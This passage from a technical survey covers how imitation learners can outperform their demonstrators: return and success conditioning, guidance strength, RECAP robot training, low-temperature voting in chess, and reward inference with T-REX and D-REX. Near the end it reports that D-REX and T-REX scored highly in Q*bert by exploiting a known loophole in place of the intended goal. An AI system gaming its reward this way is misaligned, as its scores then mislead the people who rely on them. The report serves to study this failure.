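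Choosing the target return is still awkward. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* that users generally set it above the theoretical maximum, and that a target much too high or too low harms performance. Their improvement to Decision Transformer keeps this practice. It feeds the return into the representation of the state instead of giving it a separate place in the sequence, which shortens the sequence by a third and raises the scores.

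### The formula behind the request

With enough data and a large enough network, training on labelled runs recovers the probability of each action given the state and the outcome. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show what this probability amounts to. Write β for the behaviour policy. In state s, the probability that the recorded action is a and the outcome is ω equals β(a | s) · P(ω | s, a). Dividing by the overall probability of the outcome in that state gives

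π(a | s, ω) = β(a | s) · P(ω | s, a) / P(ω | s)

So the policy multiplies each action's recorded frequency by the factor by which that action raises or lowers the chance of the outcome. An action that makes no difference keeps its recorded frequency, and one that nobody took stays at zero.

In the example of the three records, a1 and a2 each have a frequency of ½ at S. Suppose the request is 8. Every run that took a2 at S earned 8 and no run that took a1 did, so half the runs from S earned it. The formula gives a2 a probability of ½ × 1 ÷ ½ = 1, so the policy takes a2 and earns 8. Likewise, if the request is 10 from T, the policy takes b2 at M. Requesting the best recorded return from each start therefore earns (8 + 8 + 10)/3 = 8.67 on average, better than the clone's 7.67 but far below the possible 13.33.

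If the request at S is 15, the formula becomes 0/0, which is undefined, because no run from S earned that return. A network will still output something, which depends on the pattern it has fitted. At S, the data pairs a return of 5 with a1 and a return of 8 with a2. The simplest trend through those two points is that a2 becomes more likely as the requested return rises, so a request for 15 makes the network more confident of a2, which is the wrong action and earns 8.

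The first step is the only obstacle. If the policy took a1, it would earn 5, and the target would fall to 10 on arrival at M. In the data, the run from T reached M with 10 still to come and took b2. A network that reads only the current state and target would copy that action and complete the 15-point plan. A transformer that also reads the earlier steps would be less likely to do so, because no run in its data started with a1 and then had 10 still to come.

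Brandfonbrener and colleagues turn this into a condition on the data. If nothing happens by chance and the request equals the best achievable return, outcome conditioning gives the best policy, provided that the behaviour policy achieves that return from every starting state with some probability α above zero. They call this return coverage. It is more demanding than what backups require, which is only that the individual steps appear somewhere, and it is why outcome conditioning cannot in general join parts of different runs. With a little chance in the environment, the shortfall from the requested return can be as large as

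ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

where ε bounds the probability that a step departs from its usual result and H is the number of steps. The rarer the requested return, the more a small amount of chance can matter, because the few runs that earned it may have been lucky.

New data can supply the missing coverage. The plain clone of the three records mixes its choices at M, so one in four of its runs from S earns 15. Half of the clone's runs that begin with a1 earn 15, and none that begin with a2 do, so a return-conditioned policy trained on a record of the clone's runs would always choose a1 when asked for 15. The original upside-down proposal, in which the agent keeps acting, can in this way find plans that the same method cannot extract from a fixed dataset.

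### Success conditioning as a cautious improvement

In many applications, the only outcome is success or failure. Language-model developers sample many answers to a question, keep the correct ones and fine-tune the model on them. Robotics researchers do the same with attempts at a task. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, calls this success conditioning.

When the outcome is success, P(success | s, a) is simply the action's value under the behaviour policy, Q(s, a), and P(success | s) is the value of the state, V(s). The formula becomes

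π₊(a | s) = β(a | s) · Q(s, a) / V(s)

A policy that only imitates successful runs still favours actions in proportion to their value, even though nobody has estimated that value. But it does not take the maximum over actions, and it has no backups to carry the value of the best later choice to earlier states.

Russo proves that this policy is the exact solution of an optimisation problem:

maximise Σₛ d(s) · Σₐ π(a | s) · A(s, a)

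subject to Σₛ d₊(s) · χ²(s) ≤ Σₛ d₊(s) · I(s)

The first line is the expected advantage of the new policy's actions in the states that the old policy visits, with d(s) as the expected number of visits. The second line limits how far the policy may move, and d₊(s) counts visits in successful runs only. The distance is the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(s) = Σₐ β(a | s) · (π(a | s)/β(a | s) − 1)²

and the limit depends on I(s), which Russo calls action-influence. It is the variance of Q across the behaviour policy's own actions, divided by V². Trust-region methods, a well-known family of reinforcement learning algorithms, solve problems of the same form, but their designers choose the limit by hand. Here the data fixes it.

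Suppose a task has a single decision between two actions. The good action succeeds 90% of the time, but people choose it only 10% of the time. The bad action succeeds 10% of the time, and people choose it the other 90%. The overall success rate is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. Half of those successes came from each action, so a policy that imitates them chooses each action half the time and succeeds 50% of the time. If a second policy imitates the successes from the first policy's own attempts, it chooses the good action 90% of the time and succeeds 82% of the time. A third round raises the success rate to 89%. Each round multiplies the odds of choosing the good action by nine, the ratio between the two actions' success rates.

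Russo proves that three quantities are equal at every state: the relative gain in expected success from changing the action there, the chi-squared distance moved, and the action-influence. In the first round, the success rate rose by 0.32 from 0.18, a relative gain of 1.78, and the other two quantities are also 1.78.

The step is conservative because Q cannot exceed 1, so no action's probability can grow by more than a factor of 1/V. If the behaviour policy succeeds half the time, the new policy can at most double the frequency of any action, even one that never fails. The chi-squared distance penalises dropping an action lightly and adopting a rare one heavily. Under a fixed chi-squared limit, the highest probability a policy can give an action of frequency δ shrinks like √δ, whereas under the KL limit behind advantage-weighted regression it shrinks only like 1/log(1/δ). For an action that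 people took once in 10,000 times, those expressions are 0.01 and about 0.11.

Sometimes imitating the successes barely changes the policy. In Russo's example, two equally common actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Imitation raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which closes 1% of the gap to the better action. The policy would need about 110 such rounds to choose the better action 90% of the time, whereas a learner with enough data could compare the two averages and switch at once. This failure is at least easy to detect, because a developer can measure how much the policy has changed without running it, and the identity implies that a policy that has hardly changed has hardly improved.

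Exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate from any state, a guarantee most offline methods lack. The proof assumes that success is binary and that one memoryless policy produced the data. If the data come from a mixture of demonstrators, the state has to include the history of the run. Developers with graded returns often count every run above some threshold as a success. Russo shows that a fairly high threshold can increase the improvement, but one set too high starts to reward erratic actions.

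Success conditioning becomes ordinary reinforcement learning when it is repeated often enough. If the developer collects new runs after every small training step, each step points in exactly the same direction as a step of REINFORCE, a classic algorithm that adjusts a policy directly towards higher expected reward. The imitation objective stays the same, and the developer only collects new data more often.

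### Turning up the strength

A single round of conditioning is often too timid, and a learner with a fixed dataset cannot collect new attempts for a second. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, strengthen the step instead. Their method, CFGRL, takes its initials from classifier-free guidance, a technique that image generators use to follow a prompt more closely. It aims at the policy

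π(a | s) ∝ β(a | s) · f(A(s, a))^w

where ∝ means that the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. They prove that this product policy is at least as good as β for any w of zero or more, as long as f is never negative and never falls as the advantage rises. Success conditioning is the case where f is proportional to Q and w = 1. With an exponential f, the formula gives advantage-weighted regression.

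In the task with two actions, setting w = 2 multiplies the good action's frequency by 0.9² and the bad one's by 0.1². The odds become 9 to 1 and the success rate 82%, the same result as two rounds of conditioning. The results match because the task has only one decision. In a longer task, each new round of conditioning uses the outcomes of actions under the improved policy, while a larger w only gives more weight to their outcomes under the original one. In the variant of the three records where nine out of ten visits to M ended in b1, a1 appears to be worth 6 and a2 appears to be worth 8, so a larger w only raises the probability of a2, the wrong action.

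CFGRL sets w after training. A single network learns to generate actions with a label that marks them as good and, for a random tenth of the examples, with the label left blank. It is a flow model, which starts from random noise and moves it in small steps until it becomes an action. At each step the program computes two directions, one with the label and one without, and follows

v = v(no label) + w · (v(good) − v(no label))

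Setting w = 0 gives a plain clone, w = 1 gives the conditioned policy, and higher values exaggerate the difference between them. Changing w takes no retraining, whereas advantage-weighted regression and TD3+BC need a new training run for each strength.

Too much exaggeration can make the policy worse. Suppose that in some state the recorded actions are spread around 2, and the good ones are spread equally widely around 3. With w = 3, the formula centres the policy on 5, where there may be no recorded actions. In the experiments, performance generally rose with w but sometimes fell beyond a certain point. Frans and colleagues think this happened because the policy had moved too far from the data.

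They tested one version with no value function, in which the label is a goal and f is the probability of reaching it. Using w = 3 on every task raised success from 4% to 30% in the largest maze for a simple moving point, and from 13% to 37% on moving a single cube using camera images. There was no gain with two cubes and no images (3% and 2%), and success on the hardest puzzles stayed at zero. The evidence that w = 3 should beat w = 1 is experimental, because the theorem only compares these policies with a clone that has no goal.

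The other version of CFGRL used action values learned by implicit Q-learning to label an action good if its advantage was zero or more. Frans and colleagues compared it with advantage-weighted regression, using the same values and an equally flexible policy. On one robot-arm task, CFGRL succeeded 50.0% of the time and advantage-weighted regression 15.6%, but in a large point maze the figures were 75.0% and 98.3%. These labels make f either 0 or 1, so raising it to a higher power changes nothing, and in theory all values of w above zero should give the same policy. In practice the results did vary with w, a mismatch that Frans and colleagues acknowledge. At least some of the benefit of guidance therefore comes from how neural networks extrapolate and not from the product formula.

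### Advantage labels on real robots

*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) used advantage labels to train robots at the company Physical Intelligence. Its method, RECAP, improves a vision-language-action model, a large network that receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. The model had already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot. For each new task, the team added demonstrations, let the robot practise, and in most cases had experts take over by remote control when it made a mistake.

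After each round of practice, people label every attempt as a success or a failure. A second network, the value function, is then trained to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for attempts that fail. It learns from observed results, without backups. An action's advantage compares the state of the task 50 steps later with what the value function predicted when the action was taken. The advantage is high if the task is closer to completion than predicted.

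The program then adds the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the model's input, and the model learns to imitate all the actions, good and bad, each with its label. When the robot is in use, the label is always positive. The threshold for a positive label varies by task, and usually about 40% of the robot's own practice qualifies. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow policy, Amin and colleagues raised the threshold so that only about 10% qualified. They always label human corrections positive, because they assume the experts correct well.

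The gains below are relative to the same model after training on demonstrations of the task. Throughput means successful completions per hour.

| Task | Time limit | Unaided attempts | Attempts with corrections | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 300 in each of two rounds | none | Throughput up by about 50% |
| Varied laundry | 500 s | 450 | 287 | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
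| Double espresso | 200 s | 414 | 429 | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Box assembly | 600 s | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds | Throughput doubled |

Final success rates were above 90% on every task except the varied laundry, which Amin and colleagues scored on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. Box assembly slowed after the first round, then improved. In a narrower test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where the earlier policy often folded it wrongly. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time.

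These gains combine the effects of more data, data from the robot's own mistakes, expert corrections and the labels. The T-shirt task had no corrections, so they can't explain its gains. Amin and colleagues also trained the model on that task's data in two other ways. Advantage-weighted regression gave a reasonable success rate but slower folding. PPO, a widely used trust-region algorithm, remained stable only with very small policy changes and did not perform well. Labelling was therefore the best of the three ways of using the value function. Amin and colleagues didn't compare these methods with simply cloning the successful attempts, so the results don't show how much the value function itself contributed.

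Amin and colleagues also tried guidance, but high settings pushed actions towards the edge of what the model had learned and could make the robot's movements too aggressive. They relied mainly on the threshold, which has a similar effect during training, and used moderate guidance of 1.5 to 2.5 where it helped.

RECAP trains its policy by pure imitation, with no reward in the objective. But deciding which actions to label positive requires a learned estimate of how good each action was compared with what usually happens. That estimate is an explicit optimality term, moved from the objective into the labels. The term is modest because the values describe the mixture of people and earlier policies that produced the data, so each round makes a single improvement on that mixture. Amin and colleagues accept that action values learned from backups could be better in principle, but they estimated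 values from observed results because this was simple and reliable.

Labelling each attempt only as a success or a failure would have removed the need for a value function, but every step of an attempt would then get the same label. If a robot folds a box perfectly and then drops it, all the good folding counts as failure, while every step of a slow, clumsy attempt that succeeds counts as good. A value function can separate the good steps from the bad within one attempt, but the policy will imitate a bad action wherever the value function has wrongly labelled it positive.

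## The view that imitation averages out individual errors

Value-based learning and outcome conditioning both need some information about which behaviour worked. Other researchers argue that a model can outplay the people it imitates without it, because people who make different mistakes still tend to agree on the right move.

An early example was Maia, a set of nine chess programs that predict the moves of players at nine skill levels on Lichess, a free chess site. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that each version played above the level of the players it learned from. They compare playing Maia 1100, which was trained on games by players rated 1100 to 1199, to playing a committee of such players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

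### From an average to a vote

In *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues turned this idea into a theory. Each of k experts answers inputs x, and fᵢ(y | x) is the probability that expert i gives the answer y. An "expert" here is anyone who contributed data, however weak. The score R(f) is the average reward for answers drawn from f, over a set of test inputs. A trained model f̂ transcends its experts if

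R(f̂) > max over i of R(fᵢ)

The model therefore has to beat the best contributor over the whole test, which is harder than beating the average one.

The theory assumes that the learner has unlimited data and can fit any function, and that every expert is equally likely to have answered any given input. The trained model's answer probabilities are then the plain average of the experts'. Sampling from the model gives the average of the experts' scores, just as an exact clone keeps the average return of its data. An average can't exceed its largest member, so sampling never achieves transcendence.

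Lowering the temperature makes the model favour common answers more strongly. Before sampling, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a temperature of 1 changes nothing. As τ approaches 0, the model always gives the most common answer, which amounts to a vote among the experts that an answer can win without a majority. Zhang and colleagues prove that low temperatures produce transcendence exactly when this vote beats the best expert.

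Suppose that three experts answer three equally common questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three patterns of error.

| Pattern of error | Each expert | Model, τ = 1 | Model, τ = 0.5 | Model, τ near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each expert gets a different question wrong | 67% | 67% | 80% | 100% |
| Each knows a different answer and guesses among four options on the other questions | 50% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
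| Each knows a different answer, and the other two experts share one wrong belief | 33% | 33% | 20% | 0% |

In the first pattern, two experts out of three are right about every question. In the second, only one expert knows the answer to each question, but the other two spread their guesses evenly over all four options. The right answer gets half of the probability and each wrong answer gets a sixth, so the vote is still correct. In the third, the two experts who are wrong give the same wrong answer and win every vote, which makes the model worse than any of the experts.

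A vote can also improve on a single demonstrator. If one person knows the best action but sometimes picks an action at random, that person's repeated attempts serve as the votes, and sampling at a low temperature removes the random errors.

### The chess experiment

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on transformers with 50 million parameters, which they called ChessFormers. The architecture in *Chessformer* (2026) is different. They took their data from about a billion Lichess games played between January and October 2023, and trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500.

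The models learned to predict the next character in games written as text. Their input did not include a board, the rules or the players' ratings. To measure the models' strength, Zhang and colleagues had each one play 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess engine. A model lost the game if it failed five times in a row to produce a legal move.

The models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. They surpassed their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model capped at 1500 did not surpass its cap.

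Most of the gain came from a small share of positions. Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that the weakest model had played at low temperature and compared each move with 100 moves sampled at temperature 1 from the same position. By Stockfish's estimates, the low temperature raised the chance of winning from 37.80% to 39.95% on average, a gain of 2.15 percentage points, but the gain exceeded 5 points in some positions. In one example, Black loses a lot of material unless a rook moves to one particular square, and lowering the temperature shifted the model's probability toward that move.

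They attribute the third model's failure to less diverse data. On their account, a player rated 1000 may resemble a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 who makes them. They measured how varied people's moves were in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games, and found that variety fell as the rating cap rose. This fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it, since there were only three datasets and the common positions came mainly from openings and endgames. Varied moves also need not reflect independent errors, because players can choose between several good moves. The first two models both stopped near 1500, so the limit could instead lie in what a small model can learn from the text of games.

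Maia provides a separate test because its networks see the board. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, found that at low temperature the weakest versions seemed to outperform the players they imitate, but each stronger version improved by much less than the players did. The version trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 fell hundreds of rating points short of them, except in very fast games. This contradicts the Maia team's statement that every version plays above its training range. Clones of top Go players also fell short, reaching only a middling expert level. Adding a short search that compared moves by estimated value made the programs much stronger, and some settings won over 90% of games against the original clone. Strong players seem to gain much of their advantage from looking ahead, which a vote over single moves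 doesn't reproduce.

### Denoising, selection and generalisation

Abreu and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can outperform every contributor to its training data, and removing independent errors is only one of them. In 2025 they tested all three with simulated experts who write about a network of facts. The people and places in the network are fictional, so a pretrained model cannot have already learned the answers.

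Skill denoising, the vote described above, requires the experts to cover the same questions and make independent errors. In the experiment, each expert knew as little as 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A small language model trained on the writing of 100 such experts answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

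Skill selection requires people to write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer writes 90% of the text about law and a cryptographer writes the other 10%, with the shares reversed for cryptography. Each is always right about their own subject and always wrong about the other. On a test split evenly between the subjects, each person scores 50%, but a plain clone scores 90% even at temperature 1. The proof that sampling never achieves transcendence doesn't apply here, because the two experts aren't equally likely to have answered each question. The clone is still no more accurate than its data, which was already 90% correct.

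For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that transcendence requires

E[ (r_a(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a | x) − g(b | x)) ] > 0

where r_a(x) is the expected reward of expert a on input x, and g(a | x) is the probability that a wrote the answer to it. In other words, the expert who is better on a question must also tend to be the one who writes about it more. In the experiment, experts knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in particular topics. The researchers varied how strictly the experts kept to those topics. Accuracy rose with strictness, and with enough experts the model was right almost every time.

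Skill generalisation covers questions that no single expert can answer. An example is asking for the currency of a person's country of birth when one expert knows the country and another knows its currency. Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model until it knew nearly all the individual facts. They also gave it 80,000 examples that combined two facts known to the same expert. When a question combined facts from different experts, the model was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing from simple associations between words. Varying the wording of the training text raised accuracy to 37%. Letting the model write down the intermediate fact first raised it above 60%, because some expert could answer each of the two resulting questions.

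### Shared mistakes and rare right answers

Human chess players share many mistakes. CSSLab (2020), the University of Toronto group that hosts the Maia project, points out that weak players' blunders would be unpredictable if they were random. Yet when a player made a terrible blunder, such as giving away a queen, Maia predicted the exact move more than a quarter of the time. In one position, the Maia models predict that players stop making a tempting but wrong pawn move only at a rating of around 1500, so a vote among weaker players would probably choose that move.

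Adding voters does not remove the errors they share. A theorem in *Odds Law* (2026) applies to voters who err independently except for the effect of a shared circumstance, such as a misleading question. As the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the probability of a circumstance in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If 10% of chess positions are like this, a majority vote among many players will be wrong in about 10% of positions. According to *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), correlated errors can make the vote worse than the average voter, but never more than twice as likely to be wrong.

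Language models share mistakes too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so on about 14% of questions the vote was wrong even though at least one model had the correct answer.

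The same can happen when a single model answers a question many times. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), three models made 16 attempts at each of 150 questions. The most common answer was right 78.4% of the time. In 43% of the cases where it was wrong, the right answer was among the other attempts. Picking it out would require judging answers by something other than how common they are.

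Lowering the temperature makes a correct but rare action even rarer. In the variant of the three records where nine out of ten visits to M ended in b1, a clone that samples takes the valuable action b2 one time in ten, while a clone that follows the vote never takes it. Some methods designed for noisy demonstrations have a similar weakness. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) describes one, BCND, that gives more weight to the most common behaviour because it assumes this behaviour is clean and optimal.

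Even when experts choose correctly most of the time, a model that imitates them may give a wrong action the highest probability. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) consider a model that cannot tell n situations apart. Each situation has its own correct action, which appears in the data with probability 1 − p, and all of them share an easy alternative, such as repeating the last step, which appears with probability p. The best the model can do is give each correct action a probability of (1 − p)/n and the easy one p. With five situations and p = 0.3, each correct action gets 14% and the easy one 30%. Choosing the most probable action, as a majority vote does, then gives the easy action every time, although the experts chose correctly 70% of the time.

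Pipis and colleagues think this helps explain why language models get stuck repeating themselves. On competition mathematics at low temperature, a model with 1.5 billion parameters got stuck in 76% of its responses, and a related model with 32 billion parameters got stuck in 37%. Raising the temperature mostly stopped the loops, but the smaller models still took longer than necessary to reach an answer.

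### When one vote changes the next state

The proofs about voting treat each decision separately and assume test inputs resemble training inputs. In a longer task, each action helps determine the next state, and the first step with the most votes may not belong to the plan with the most votes.

Suppose 40% of people begin with step a and all continue the same way, while 60% begin with step b and divide equally among six continuations. A vote at each step chooses b, which leads to a plan that only 10% of people followed, although 40% followed the plan that starts with a. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proposes raising the probability of whole sequences to a power instead. With a power of 2, this rule begins with a 73% of the time, while applying the equivalent temperature at each step does so 31% of the time. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs*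 (2026) reports that existing methods fail to sample accurately from this distribution with a realistic amount of computing. Even an exact method would find the most popular plan, which may not be the best.

Noise also changes which states the data contains. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert whose action is replaced by a faulty one with probability η at each step. The learner sees only the noisy runs but has to match the expert without the noise. In the worst case, the number of H-step runs it needs grows like (1 − η)^(−H), because long runs without an error are rare and the data after an error may show only states that the noise-free expert would never visit. With a 10% error rate, 12% of 20-step runs contain no error, compared with about one in 38,000 runs of 100 steps.

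This exponential growth disappears if the learner can act for itself and ask the noisy expert what to do in the states it reaches. For an expert who always has one correct action, Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of rounds needed need not depend on the length of the task. The learner doesn't have to know the noise in advance, provided that

α · (1 + ρ) < 1

where α is the highest possible error rate and ρ is the largest share of the errors that can fall on any one wrong action. This condition ensures that the correct action gets more votes than any wrong one. Voting therefore still works, but the learner has to collect votes in the states where it will act.

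In their experiments, a model had to add 31 numbers modulo 7, step by step, after learning from a noisy teacher. It learned nothing from cloning the teacher's runs. Their method, which always took the learner's most likely action and asked the teacher about the resulting states, achieved perfect accuracy. On school mathematics problems, a clone of a very noisy teacher scored 0% even when it always chose its most likely output. But both tests were harsh, because the addition teacher produced only random output after its first error and the mathematics teacher never solved a problem. Chess players usually keep playing sensibly after a blunder, which may be why voting worked better there.

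For continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel, the usual squared-error training learns the mean of the recorded actions rather than the most common one. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) notes that this mean may match none of the recorded actions. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the mean action is to drive straight into it.

Flow models avoid this problem by learning the whole range of recorded actions, but cloning can still give unexpected results. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) built simulated robot tasks with scripted demonstrations that imitate the smooth, varied movements of people. Success kept rising after the policies had begun to overfit, and a larger dataset from the same source sometimes gave slightly worse results. If cloning worked mainly by averaging over demonstrators, more data and a closer fit to the general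 pattern should help. Park and Levine suggest that an overfitted policy may stay close to the nearest recorded movement and so avoid unfamiliar states, though they haven't confirmed this.

Park and Levine also found that policies choosing one action at a time failed almost completely on two tasks, even with an unlimited supply of new demonstrations. Policies that committed to 25 actions at once did much better. One possible reason is that a demonstrator follows a plan over many steps, while a policy that sees only the current state can switch between different people's plans. When they had the script that produced the demonstrations make a new plan at every step, the gap shrank but did not disappear. Giving the policy the recent history, which should help identify the plan, made it better at predicting recorded actions but could make it worse at the task.

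## The view that one should infer the goal and then pursue it

A vote over recorded actions cannot choose a good action that hardly anyone took, so some researchers try to infer what people were aiming for. They hold that people's behaviour reveals their goal better than it achieves it. For example, someone who keeps missing the puck still shows where they want it to go, and a robot that infers this can aim better than they did.

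Inverse reinforcement learning puts this view into practice by inferring a reward function from behaviour, then using ordinary reinforcement learning to find a policy that earns as much of that reward as possible. Inferring the reward depends on generalisation, because the reward has to be right even in situations that no demonstrator reached, while the policy comes from explicit optimisation.

A goal can carry over to a new agent even when the demonstrated actions do not. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) considers competent demonstrators whose constraints prevent them from showing the robot's best behaviour. Its method learns a measure of progress from the states they reach. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) makes a related theoretical distinction between assuming that the demonstrator belongs to a known class and assuming that the reward does. It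 focuses on the second assumption, which does not specify how a demonstrator chooses among correct answers.

Standard inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward under which the demonstrations are nearly optimal. If the demonstrations are poor, the best policy for that reward will usually be poor too. To outperform the demonstrations, the learner needs some information about which behaviour was better.

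### Learning a reward from ranked runs

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, inferred the goal from a ranking. Their method, T-REX, takes recorded runs ordered from worst to best, without scores or actions, and fits a reward function to explain the order.

A neural network gives each state a reward, and the sum of these rewards is the predicted return R(τ) of a trajectory τ. Training minimises

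L = − Σ log [ exp R(τⱼ) / (exp R(τᵢ) + exp R(τⱼ)) ]

over pairs in which τⱼ ranks above τᵢ. The fraction is the predicted probability that τⱼ is the better run. If the network gives the better run a return of 3 and the worse run a return of 1, this probability is 0.88 and the pair adds 0.13 to the loss. With the returns swapped, the pair would add 2.13. Only the difference between the two returns matters.

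Twelve runs make only 66 pairs, so T-REX takes short clips from the runs and labels each pair of clips by how the runs they came from were ranked. Some of these labels are wrong, because a poor run can contain a good stretch, but the network gets thousands of examples. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy by trial and error, using the network's output as the reward. T-REX therefore needs access to the environment, which a strictly offline learner lacks, but nobody has to score the new attempts.

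Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on three simulated robots that had to move forward as fast as possible. The demonstrations came from a program early in its training and were ranked by their true returns. T-REX was compared with BCO, which infers the missing actions and then clones the behaviour, and GAIL, which trains a policy to match the demonstrations so closely that a second network cannot distinguish the two. The table gives the distance travelled.

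| Robot | Demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX | BCO | GAIL | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah | Worst 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 23.6 | 8.4 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah | Worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 57.1 | 26.3 | 199.1 |
| Hopper | Worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper | Worst 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 4.4 | 11.0 | 15.9 |
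| Hopper | Worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 4.6 | 12.6 | 15.9 |
| Ant | Worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 182.2 |
| Ant | Worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 26.6 | 5.8 | 182.2 |

T-REX travelled further than the best demonstration in seven of the eight cases. The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, with the larger set of demonstrations. There the best demonstration travelled 54.6, BCO 26.6 and T-REX only 7.3. Brown and colleagues found that T-REX's learned reward was less closely correlated with the true reward on Ant than on the other robots. The better demonstrations greatly helped BCO, which copies behaviour directly, but hardly helped T-REX.

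T-REX beat the best of its twelve demonstrations in seven of eight Atari games, counting the best of three training runs. In Breakout it scored 221 against a best demonstration of 32, but in Hero it scored 0 against 13,235. When paid workers ranked the demonstrations from videos, they agreed with the true order on 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. Using these rankings, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five games.

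T-REX also doesn't need a human ranking if the data is the log of a program that improved as it played. Ranking the HalfCheetah runs by when they were recorded gave distances of 51.4, 54.9 and 154.7, similar to those in the table. A policy trained simply to imitate such a log would match only its average performance.

### Making a ranking by adding noise

Most datasets have neither a ranking nor a useful order. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, create a ranking by making a cloned policy worse on purpose. Their method, D-REX, clones the demonstrations and runs the clone at several noise levels ε, where ε is the probability of taking a random action. D-REX ranks every noisier run below every less noisy one, then trains a reward function with the T-REX loss.

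Suppose the clone chooses the best action with probability β, and there are so many actions that a random choice is almost always wrong. Over T steps, the expected number of wrong actions is

T · (1 − β(1 − ε))

With β = 0.6 and 100 steps, that comes to 40 wrong actions without noise, 70 at ε = 0.5 and 100 at ε = 1. The calculation leaves out that one mistake can lead to another, but in tests on two simulated robots and seven Atari games, performance did fall almost steadily as noise increased.

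D-REX cannot use noise to detect a mistake that the demonstrator makes consistently. If a driver always hesitates before a turn, the least noisy runs contain the most hesitation, so the network can learn to reward it. D-REX works best when the demonstrator's choices are mostly sensible and the remaining faults, such as slowness, do not look like improvements over random behaviour.

In the best of three training runs, D-REX outperformed the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks. The exception was Pong, where D-REX scored −9.5 and the clone 8.6. On HalfCheetah, D-REX scored 973, while the best demonstration scored 188 and the clone −116. On Hopper it averaged 2,072, almost double the best demonstration, but GAIL averaged 2,700. To check whether the learned reward was just a bonus for staying alive, Brown and colleagues trained another agent with a reward of 1 for every time step. D-REX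 outperformed that agent in every Atari game except Pong.

A high score does not prove that the learner has inferred the goal. In Q*bert, D-REX scored 22,544 against a best demonstration of 850 by exploiting a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. T-REX also scored highly in that game by using a trick that appeared in no demonstration, even though its learned reward poorly predicted the true returns of better runs.

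### When extrapolation must succeed

The D-REX paper also proves a sufficient condition for beating the demonstrator. It assumes that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, with the absolute values of the weights adding up to at most 1. The learned policy then outperforms the average demonstration if

J(best policy) − J(demonstrations) > ε_Φ + 2 · ε_max / (1 − γ)

Here J is the expected discounted return under the true reward, and ε_max is the largest error in the learned reward at any state. The term ε_Φ measures how much the features encountered by the learned policy differ from those encountered by the best one. The proof does not need this term if reinforcement learning finds the best policy for the learned reward.

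With γ = 0.99, the last term is 200 times the largest error. If no state's reward is wrong by more than 0.01, T-REX or D-REX must beat any demonstrator whose average return is more than 2 below the best possible, provided the optimisation succeeds. The reward error must be smaller when the demonstrator is better or the horizon is longer.

The condition is hard to verify because it covers every state, including those that no demonstration reached. Brown and colleagues estimate that each random comparison halves the set of wrong reward functions, so seven comparisons would eliminate 99% of them. But this estimate assumes that comparisons are drawn from all possible trajectories. Noisy runs of one clone are a much narrower sample, so further comparisons between them may rule out only reward functions that were already eliminated.

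### Two rewards that fit one ranking

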